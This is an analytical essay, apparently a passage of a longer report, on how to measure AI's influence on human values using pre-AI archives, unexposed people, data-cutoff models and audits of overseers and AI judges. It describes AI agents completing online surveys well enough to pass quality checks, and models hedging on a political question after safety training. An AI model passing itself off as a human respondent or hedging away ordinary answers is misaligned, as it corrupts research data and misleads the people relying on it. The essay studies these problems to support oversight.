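Combining the frozen reference with the living comparison helps, but doesn't settle the matter. Let $s$ be spillover and $d$ the effect of using AI oneself, so that $a = s + d$. With equal measurement, the three survey results give

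$$55-49 = d = 6, \qquad 49-40 = m+s = 9.$$

The surveys can't show how the 9 points divide between $m$ and $s$. If all 9 were ordinary change, the AI effect would be 6 points, and if all 9 were spillover, it would be 15. The AI effect lies between these limits as long as neither $m$ nor $s$ is negative. But if ordinary change had lowered approval by 6 points instead of raising it, 43% of AI users would approve. The gap between them and the frozen reference would then be 3 points, although AI had moved them by 9.

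Sampling error comes on top of all this. For the frozen reference, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{1000}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{1000}}\approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points, so the estimate runs from 10.7 to 19.3 and excludes the true value. The living comparison, at 1.6 to 10.4, includes it. With 10,000 people in each group it would run from 4.6 to 7.4 and exclude the true value as well, because a larger sample does nothing about spillover.

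The margin for the trend estimate assumes a poll of 1,000 people every year from 2012 to 2022. With only the 2021 and 2022 polls, small errors in each would change the slope of the trend line enough that the margin five years later would be about 24 points either way.

### How fast values moved before AI

When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, in 1958, 4% approved. By 2021, 94% did, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Approval rose by an average of 1.4 points a year, but unevenly. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, it was still only 20%. In 1997 it reached 64%, up from 48% in the previous reading. That 16-point rise is larger than the whole gap in the invented example.

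Linear extrapolation would have been inaccurate here. Approval rose by 1.6 percentage points a year between 1958 and 1968, and at that rate it would have reached about 105% by 2021.

Some of the rise came from older people dying and younger ones taking their place, but many individuals must have changed their minds too. In 1991, no age group's approval exceeded 64%. By 2021, 91% of Americans aged 50 or older approved, and all of them had been at least 20 in 1991. The views of a company's pool of overseers can change in the same two ways. If many of the people who judged answers in 2022 have left by 2027, the gap between the two years' judgments may partly reflect hiring.

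Support for legal same-sex marriage shows how a long trend can reverse. Gallup figures reported by Fortune (2026) show that support among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% by 2026. Someone who extended a straight line from 1996 through 2022 would have expected about 78% in 2026. If they attributed the whole shortfall to AI, they would report that it had turned 13% of the population against same-sex marriage.

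Party politics is a more likely cause than AI. Republican support, which Gallup put at 55% in 2021 and 2022, fell to 37% in 2026, while the views of Democrats and independents were largely stable. To cause this, AI would have had to influence Republicans far more than everyone else, which isn't impossible. A frozen reference from 2022 would show the same fall whatever the cause.

Some groups' values also change faster than others'. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao et al., 2026) followed 28 Chinese and 23 American groups, defined by sex, age, education and income, through three waves of the World Values Survey. The American groups' answers were more volatile, and in both countries younger groups were more sensitive to outside events. This complicates the living comparison, because younger people also tend to use AI more, and their values might have changed more even without it. The analysis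 used only each group's most common answer, so it will have missed smaller shifts.

A researcher could reduce the problem by choosing questions on which opinion had barely changed for decades. Opinion changed little in most of the survey pairs in *ChronoCulture*, so there are plenty of such questions, and $m$ is probably small for them. But AI may hardly change those opinions either, and questions about AI agents, which overseers increasingly face, have no long history to check.

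### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

The best-tested use of a pre-AI archive as a baseline is measuring changes in vocabulary. During the pandemic, epidemiologists estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applied this idea to words.

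1. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 out of PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and recorded which words each one contained.
2. For every word and year, they calculated the share of abstracts that used it at least once. They kept the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024.
3. They extended each word's change between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. If $p_t$ is the word's share in year $t$, its expected share in 2024 is $$q = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0).$$ They left out 2023 because AI might already have affected it. If a word was in decline, they assumed that it would stay at its 2022 level, which makes the estimate of excess use more cautious.
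4. They subtracted the expected share from the real one. A word that rose from 10% of abstracts in 2021 to 11% in 2022 should reach 13% in 2024, so if it reached 18%, the excess would be 5 points.
5. They sorted the words with the largest excess into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without knowing which year each came from.

In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. That year 454 words passed the threshold for excess use, compared with a pandemic peak of 190 in 2021. Almost all the excess words during the pandemic were content words like "remdesivir", while almost all those in 2024 were style words.

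The researchers then counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a given group. A group of 291 rarer style words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a chatbot can process an abstract without adding any of these words. For comparison, four words that mark papers about COVID-19 gave an excess of 6.9 points in 2021.

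The result is convincing largely because Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one point. Ordinary change in scientific vocabulary is so slow and steady that an excess of five points stands out, even with a two-year baseline. With over a million abstracts a year, sampling error hardly matters. Moral opinion, by contrast, can move by 16 points between polls, and pollsters question a thousand people per poll.

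Even so, the method can't distinguish an author who used AI from one who started writing "crucial" more often after reading it often. Kobak and colleagues expected the effect of such reading to be much smaller and slower than that of using AI directly.

Members of the same group later improved the estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted a line to the sixty months from 2018 to 2022. For December 2025 it predicted that 33% of abstracts would contain the word "these", but 50% did. Suppose a share $\beta$ of abstracts had help from AI, and that a share $L$ of those contain the word. If the expected share is $Q$, the share containing it is

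$$P=(1-\beta)Q+\beta L.$$

$L$ is unknown but can't exceed 1, so $\beta$ must be at least $(P-Q)/(1-Q)$. For the word "these", that minimum is $0.17/0.67$, or 25%, rather than the 17% that simple subtraction gives. Combining many marker words, the team estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI by December 2025. They found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, but in only 32% of passages of the same length from methods sections.

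Holzwarth and colleagues accept that the baseline weakens every year. It is now used to estimate what people would have written three years after its last data point. In the meantime, some people may have copied AI's style, while others avoid words they associate with it.

### From writing to speech

A word in an abstract may come straight from a chatbot without the author adopting it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies speech. The current version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026 that a program selected because they sounded unscripted. To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the researchers had several of its models polish texts from before its release and compared the results with the originals.

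They dealt with earlier trends by building a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words that stands in for how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not come out. If $y_{j,t}$ is how often comparison word $j$ occurs in month $t$, the mixture is

$$\hat y_t=\sum_j w_j\,y_{j,t},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

The study compared "delve" with a weighted mixture of 100 words that had followed a similar course and that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids. It set the weights so that the mixture followed "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's release. It excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. Unlike a straight line, such a mixture can follow ups and downs that the words share.

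Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more frequent in science and technology podcasts than the mixture predicted, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The researchers then treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the affected one, and none departed as sharply from its own control. They also tested 28 earlier dates in place of the release date. On average, use of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most did not accelerate at those dates, but it did at the actual release. The effect on "delve" was weaker in a sample of all kinds of podcasts, at about 9%, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

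The rise later reversed. In the last six months of data, "delve" was 15% below its predicted level in science podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then people had mocked the word in newspapers and on social media, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Someone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise. AI's influence on values could reverse in a similar way if people began to reject opinions that sounded like a chatbot's.

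An experiment suggests that chatbots can cause such changes directly. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same word from a pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

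A synthetic control works only if AI doesn't affect the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues say they can't guarantee. This is a much bigger problem for values. To study approval of workplace monitoring, researchers would need other moral questions that had moved with it for years and that AI doesn't affect. Opinions about privacy or employers' rights might have moved with it, but AI may well be changing those opinions too. Data on values is also much scarcer. The podcasts provide 72 monthly readings before the release, whereas the World Values Survey is repeated in a country only about every five years.

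### Studies of political opinion

No study seems to have applied the excess-word method to moral vocabulary such as "cruel", "duty" or "unfair". The closest work from 2026 covers political language on Reddit and shows how fragile such findings can be.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to which party's members used its phrases more in Congress in 2021. To control for seasonal changes, they compared the change after 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021. Comments by liberal users became 0.003 more liberal, and comments by conservative users became more conservative by about the same amount. A shift of this size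 is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

The researchers repeated the test with the date moved back by three weeks (to about the time of the midterm elections), six months and a year, and found no similar shift. The year-earlier comparison accounts only for changes that happen every winter, not for the effects of news specific to the winter of 2022. For example, one of the Republican phrases was "gas prices", which people surely use more when petrol is expensive. To link the shift to AI, the researchers also labelled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human. This fixes the share at 30% regardless of how many comments were actually written with AI. They caution that text can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

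In the other case, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported in August 2026 that conservatives on two Reddit forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the finding that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), because the similarity score depended on comment length. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so the end of that decline looked like an effect of ChatGPT. The whole result came from the $\varepsilon$ term in the formula.

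Liu then used all six million comments but compared only those of similar length. The shift among conservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. But when the baseline began in 2021 instead of 2019, the shift was 0.61 and statistically significant, and the shift among progressives on the same forum was even larger. Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates as the turning point, and about 40% of them showed a larger difference between the two camps than ChatGPT's release date did.

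Even after the correction, comments by conservatives and progressives had grown much more alike between 2019 and 2022, and this change was complete before ChatGPT came out. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2025 could easily have blamed AI for it. Liu's companion paper, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), adds that a few prolific authors and busy threads had at first dominated the conservative forum, and that an earlier decline in similarity among conservatives came mostly from a change in who was posting.

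### Why moral words are harder than "delve"

Kobak and colleagues could treat the rise of "delve" as a sign of AI because events in the world don't give people more reason to use the word. They set content words aside because events do affect how often people use those. Moral words are mostly content words. People write "atrocity" and "hostage" more often during a war, and "corrupt" more often before an election, whether or not their standards have changed. In Liu's data, the share of conservative comments that mentioned Trump helped predict how similar those comments were, but adding a measure of the spread of AI did not improve the prediction.

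Word meanings also change. In 2021 an "agent" who signed a contract without authority was nearly always a person, but by 2026 it may be a program. If "unauthorised" now appears more often near "agent", people may have become stricter, or they may be applying the same standards to programs.

AI can also change how often people use a moral word without changing their morals. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that slightly over a thousand words in scientific writing have shifted in frequency since AI tools arrived, and "good" is one of those in decline. A word list that counted "good" as a sign of approval would show scientists becoming less approving, when they had probably let a chatbot replace the word with a fancier one.

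Whole arguments can change in the same way. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that extensive AI use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question they were meant to answer. The people who handed them in may have had opinions as firm as ever. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of one conference's papers, also warns that a shift in vocabulary mixes a change in how people write with a change in who is writing.

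### What experiments can add

Randomised experiments avoid much of this, because both groups live through the same news and answer the same questions. In one, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to chatbots that followed a set moral theory. A chatbot that put duties first made participants more inclined to do the same, by 0.77 standard deviations relative to a control group. One that weighed consequences made participants more inclined to weigh them, by 0.67 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change how much they cared about duties.

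Assistants that nobody has programmed to follow one moral theory can also shift people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes gave more weight to personally focused values afterwards than people who had only read points attributed to an AI. The difference was temporary and ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale.

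How long such effects last seems to depend on the kind of judgment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting changes in people's judgments of how immoral certain acts were, but the overall effect on how severely they would punish those acts had disappeared after two weeks.

These experiments are the cleanest evidence that $d$ is not zero. They can't provide a figure to subtract from the gap between 2022 and 2027, because an overseer's exposure lasts for years and its effects may add up, fade or reverse, as they did with "delve". Comparing the two groups also leaves out spillover, since the control group reads the same websites and talks to the same AI-using colleagues as everyone else.

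## What can unexposed people do that a frozen reference cannot, and the reverse?

Unexposed people can consider a question that nobody had asked before 2022, find out what it means and change their answer. A frozen reference can't do this, but AI can no longer influence it, and it will still exist after everyone has been exposed to AI.

An invented case helps compare unexposed people with a frozen reference. Ruth, a lonely widow, talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot that a company designed to act as a friend. One night she asks whether it missed her. The program wasn't running between their conversations, but it answers that it missed her terribly, and she goes to bed happier. An overseer has to decide whether that answer was acceptable.

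| Test | Pre-AI record | Data-cutoff model | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a new question | Only by analogy | Always gives a result, of unknown accuracy | Yes |
| Saying what a question means to them | Only if they explained it at the time | Can write an explanation, which may not match its verdict | Yes, though not always accurately |
| Changing their mind for reasons | No | Shifts with the prompt, for relevant and irrelevant changes | Yes, for good and bad reasons |
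| Knowing current events | No | Only what the prompt contains | Yes |
| Representing a population | Well in good surveys, badly in publications | Badly for subgroups | Less well each year |
| Resisting spillover | Yes, if the date is right | Yes, if the cutoff holds | No |
| Giving the same answer on repeat | Always | Yes, with the same file and settings | Mostly |
| Cost | Low | High to train, then very low | High every time |
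| Standing to speak for anyone | Its contributors, on what they addressed | None | Themselves |

### The comforting lie

Pollsters before 2022 had little reason to ask about Ruth's situation, so the archive contains mostly analogies. The closest is probably a debate about robot pets. In 2002 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a robot dog's benefits to an old person would depend on deceiving them about what it was. Far more people had written about white lies between friends, or about doctors who hide a diagnosis. In a 1961 survey, 90% of the American doctors who replied preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When other researchers repeated the questionnaire in the 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them.

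Anyone who relies on the doctors must therefore choose a year and decide that a companion is more like a doctor than a friend. Both are present-day judgments, and someone whose standards AI has already changed might make them differently.

A researcher could prompt a data-cutoff model with "When the machine told the lonely widow that it had missed her, this was" and compare the probabilities of "kind" and "cruel" as the next word. Those probabilities may depend on the words "lonely widow" and not on "machine", which the researcher could test by replacing "machine" with "nurse". If the odds barely change, the model has probably extended the way people write about human kindness to a case where it may not apply.

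An unexposed person would probably want to know some facts before answering, such as whether Ruth knows she is talking to a program and whether the company earns more when she talks for longer. Someone who at first found the lie harmless may condemn it after hearing that the company charges by the minute.

A researcher can add the same fact to a model's prompt, and the probabilities may well move in the same direction. But somebody has to think of the fact first, and the probabilities also move after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different opening phrase. On the other hand, the researcher can easily delete the fact and run the prompt again. People can't forget what they have heard about the company's prices, so measuring one argument's effect on them requires another group that hasn't heard it.

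Unexposed people also lack some relevant experience. In a March 2026 poll, 5% of Americans said they had used AI for companionship (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The unexposed group excludes all of them, so it has to judge Ruth's evenings from a description and may underrate the comfort she gets. But people who have an AI companion may defend the lie because they are attached to the companion, so it isn't obvious which group is worse placed to judge.

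Unexposed people can speak for themselves, which a frozen reference cannot do. A community could also choose some of them to speak for it, much as it chooses a jury, though never having used a chatbot doesn't entitle anyone to decide for everybody else. Someone who answered a survey in 2021 agreed only to answer particular questions, not to let researchers extend those answers to Ruth. A data-cutoff model combines the words of millions of writers without representing any of them.

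### Can a model replace living respondents?

If a model could reproduce the range of answers that living people give, researchers would have little need for an unexposed group. In an encouraging early test in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, so it was close to a data-cutoff model. But OpenAI withdrew the original version in January 2024 without publishing the model file, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

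James Bisbee and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They had ChatGPT play Americans of various backgrounds and rate how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The averages were close to those of a real survey, but the answers varied too little, and small changes to the prompt altered their distribution. The same prompt also gave significantly different results within three months. A stored model file would avoid this last problem because no company can update it.

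Too little variation is a serious fault in a reference for values. An average in the middle of the scale could mean that everyone is slightly uneasy about Ruth's companion, or that half are appalled and half see nothing wrong.

One way to get more variation is to ask the model for a group's distribution of answers instead of asking it to play individuals. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 20 times as a member of each group, and it often gave the same answer all 20 times. When they asked it directly what percentage of the group would give each answer, the result was closer to the survey in 77% of cases.

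This method works only if the model was trained on text about polls. A model with a 2021 cutoff would have thousands of polls in its training text, but talkie's training text is older than Gallup's polls.

The choice between a base model and a post-trained one also matters. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions that Pew Research Center had put to Americans in 2019. Each model answered in its own words as a survey participant, and an AI judge sorted its replies into the four options of the original question. The main measure was the total variation distance,

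$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of people and of simulated participants who chose option $i$. It is the proportion of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real ones.

The base models averaged between 0.25 and 0.27, and the post-trained ones between 0.37 and 0.46. Giving each option 25% would have scored 0.27, so the base models were hardly better than an uninformed guess on this measure. They did much better on a measure that takes near misses into account, beating the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons. When asked to estimate the percentages directly, post-trained models were generally more accurate, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.14.

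The base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Protestants to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that the models had read text up to 2024 or 2025, so nobody knows which year's opinions they were simulating. A data-cutoff model would narrow down the year, but it might distort group differences just as much.

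Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found even larger exaggerations. They gave four post-trained models the backgrounds of real people from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and had the models predict each person's answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among other people with a similar background. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

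To measure stereotyping, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers lay between groups rather than within them:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as the smallest one's. Asking such a model what older churchgoers think of Ruth's companion would probably produce a caricature of their views.

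Language models also have trouble predicting people's answers to new questions. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. They gave three models each person's background and answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical program trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions reached 58%. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the language models averaged 23%, while the statistical program reached 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on this subject.

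Even 52% overstates how well a frozen reference would do on new questions, because the prompts included the overall distribution of answers to the 14 questions. Researchers knew that distribution only because they had already asked people, and no such figures exist for a question about Ruth.

The most successful simulations of individuals start with living people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to the General Social Survey. The participants repeated only about 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. Researchers could record similar interviews with unexposed people while there are still enough of them. A model could later use the transcripts to guess their views on new cases, though by then nobody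 could ask them whether the guesses were correct.

### Who has never used AI?

The size of the unexposed group depends heavily on how exposure is defined. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half never used chatbots. A month later, only 27% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said they had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because people can use AI without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults in the February survey read the AI summaries that search engines show, and another tenth weren't sure. The other 30% said they didn't, but some of them use chatbots. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a single AI summary shifted people's attitudes.

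The remaining non-users are older, poorer and less educated than the rest of the population. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Chatbot use is 41% among people with lower incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts personal use of AI in November 2025 at about half of people with a high-school education or less, and 78% of those with a degree. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) cites Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 30% of adults who hadn't finished high school reported recent AI use in their household, compared with 46% of those with only a high-school diploma.

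A typical comparison would therefore be between overseers who work at a computer all day and a group in which retired people are heavily overrepresented. Researchers can give more weight to the young graduates in the unexposed group, but this assumes that these graduates resemble other young graduates. By now, many of them may avoid AI on principle, and someone who does so will probably dislike Ruth's companion too. The gap between users and non-users would then overstate AI's effect on the users.

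Survey samples have their own selection problem. The cumulative response rate for the February survey, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Weighting corrects for characteristics such as age and education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to answer questionnaires for years.

The group is also shrinking. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to the appendix of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though the question changed slightly in the last year. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 4% to 19%. The decline may slow, because about seven in ten non-users think they are unlikely to start in the next year. But 21% of non-users, or about a tenth of all adults, think it at least somewhat likely.

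Once the group of unexposed people is gone, nobody can rebuild it. People who give up chatbots may keep opinions they formed while using them. Children start out unexposed, but they learn from parents, teachers and books that AI has influenced. A company could pay some of today's non-users to stay away from AI, but they would have to avoid search summaries, much customer service and a growing number of jobs. The people who accepted would be unusual, and knowing that they served as a moral reference point might well affect their answers.

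### Did a person write the answer?

Researchers also need to know that the people they recruit write their own answers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues later roughly halved such use by asking people not to use language models and making it harder to copy and paste.

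Besides helping people with their writing, AI can answer surveys on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent can complete a whole survey with answers consistent enough to pass the usual quality checks, so a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that checks its members over time. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. Prolific funded a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-written, but 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online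 survey data?*, Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The researchers first tried their detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% of them failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers. Using AI for help with writing is also common on the better platforms. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% of respondents admitted to using AI for open-ended questions.

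Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among the rest. The full Mechanical Turk sample rated the practice significantly more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspicious responses. A reference group with the same problem would make AI-friendly views look like the views of people who had never used AI.

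It wouldn't take many false answers. Suppose that 40% of unexposed people think the lie to Ruth was acceptable, and that AI agents fill in a tenth of the questionnaires and approve of it 90% of the time. The survey would then report

$$0.9\times 40\% + 0.1\times 90\% = 45\%.$$

If 50% of overseers approve, half of the real ten-point gap has disappeared.

In-person interviews would prevent most of this if nobody brought a phone, but they are expensive. Pew Research Center pays its panellists $5 to $15 per survey, so a thousand people would cost $5,000 to $15,000 before paying any interviewers. A company could hardly afford to check its overseers' judgments this way every day, while running a thousand prompts through a data-cutoff model would cost very little.

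### What each can replace

An old survey can replace a new one for finding out what people thought in 2021, if pollsters asked the right question at the time. A data-cutoff model can do much of the searching and repetitive work that people would otherwise do. For example, it could go through thousands of decisions by overseers and pick out those whose reasoning would have been unusual in older text, so that people need to examine only those. The evidence from simulated respondents doesn't support using the model instead of people for new questions or for the views of particular groups.

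Unexposed people can replace the model on those questions while enough of them remain, but they can't replace the old record, because their views have changed since 2022. In a few cases, researchers can have both old and current answers from the same person. Pew Research Center has recruited people to its panel since 2014, so some current non-users probably answered questions about right and wrong before ChatGPT existed. Their old answers would show whether they already differed from people who later took up AI, which a survey of non-users today can't show.

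Suppose that in Ruth's case 70% of overseers and 45% of unexposed people approve of the lie, and the data-cutoff model gives "kind" much better odds than "cruel". These odds seem to support the overseers, but they stay the same when a researcher changes the machine to a nurse, so we learn little about companions from them. In interviews, most of the unexposed people who object say that a company is making money from Ruth's loneliness. They may just dislike AI companies, so the researcher searches newspapers from before 2022 for salespeople who befriended lonely pensioners to sell them things. If readers and judges of the time condemned this too, the objection is older than AI companions, and the overseers should have to explain why it no longer counts.

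## How could a frozen reference be used to check or restrain AI systems and their overseers?

Searching old newspapers for one disputed verdict, as in Ruth's case, takes a lot of work. A company that wants to notice value drift early needs a check it can repeat every few months, such as an audit in which overseers judge old cases. A frozen reference might also limit how far training can change an AI system, or help predict what people would have written if advanced AI didn't exist.

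### Auditing overseers with old cases

Exam markers can become stricter or more lenient over the years, so testing organisations already run audits of this kind. NAEP, the US government's regular assessment of school pupils, gives current scorers answers from an earlier round and compares their scores with the original ones. A company could audit its overseers in much the same way.

1. It collects cases on which people gave verdicts before the cutoff, such as the 170,000 comparisons of chat replies that Anthropic released in April 2022, and stores the file's hash.
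2. It decides how often to check and how large a change will count as an alarm, and writes both down before seeing any results.
3. Overseers judge a random batch of the cases, mixed in with their ordinary work. The share of their verdicts that match the old ones is the baseline.
4. At each later check, they judge a new random batch. If agreement has changed by more than the threshold, somebody investigates.

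Suppose each batch has 1,000 cases, and overseers agree with the old verdicts 80% of the time at first. Even if their standards never change, the difference between two batches has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{1000}}\approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. The usual 5% test would raise an alarm at a change of 3.5 points. With four checks a year for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm could then be as high as $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. Dividing the 5% among the 20 checks solves this, but it moves the threshold to 5.4 points. A fall in agreement to 74% would set off the alarm, while a fall to 76% probably wouldn't. The calculation also treats the 1,000 verdicts as independent. If 20 overseers judge 50 cases each, a few new colleagues can move the total by themselves.

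An audit that starts now can't measure how far overseers have already drifted since 2022. Some of the initial 20% disagreement may be drift, but some will come from different instructions and some from ordinary disagreement between people.

No company seems to have published an audit of its human overseers against pre-AI verdicts. The closest trial checked AI judges instead. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a common problem in which a company has a strong model score its product's answers, the scores fall, and nobody can tell whether the product got worse or the supplier changed the judging model. Li's remedy is to have the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that have human ratings. Changes to the product can't affect those answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

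When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the audit detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, the audit correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating a 5% significance test after every new score, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

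Li's method avoids this by keeping a running bet that the judge has drifted. For the overseers, the company could start a stake at 1 and, after each case, multiply it by 0.9 if the overseer agrees with the old verdict and by 1.4 if not. While agreement stays at 80%, the average multiplier is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times1.4=1$, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the stake after every case, raise an alarm if it reaches 20, and keep its lifetime risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If agreement falls to 74%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 315 cases. The guarantee requires knowing the baseline exactly. Li could arrange this by having the judge score the whole set at the start, but a company would have only an estimate from its first batch.

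People also remember cases, unlike Li's judges, so overseers need a fresh batch each time and the collection has to be large.

### Which cases to use, and who may know the answers

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for checking AI models that label documents, recommends a fixed set of about 100 items, including borderline ones because their labels are sensitive to changes in the model. But if five people in 2021 split three to two on a borderline moral question, another five might well have split the other way, so it is better to record the split than only the majority verdict. The protocol also warns that any later change to the set, even correcting a wrong label, makes results from different times incomparable.

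The choice of cases can also cause a false alarm. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a study of rescored exam answers, shows that the rate of exact agreement and a standard significance test can both mislead, depending on how the sample was drawn. For example, a company might choose only cases on which all five people agreed in 2021. Some of that agreement was luck, so new overseers will agree less often even if standards haven't changed.

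Overseers who know the old answers can spoil the test without meaning to. Someone who remembers that people in 2022 preferred the blunter reply may choose it again out of respect for the record, or because a low score looks bad. Agreement then stays at 80% while that person's judgments in ordinary work keep changing. Anthropic's comparisons are public, so an AI assistant may also have trained on them and suggest the old verdict to an overseer who has never seen it. Unpublished labels would be safer, but outsiders couldn't check them.

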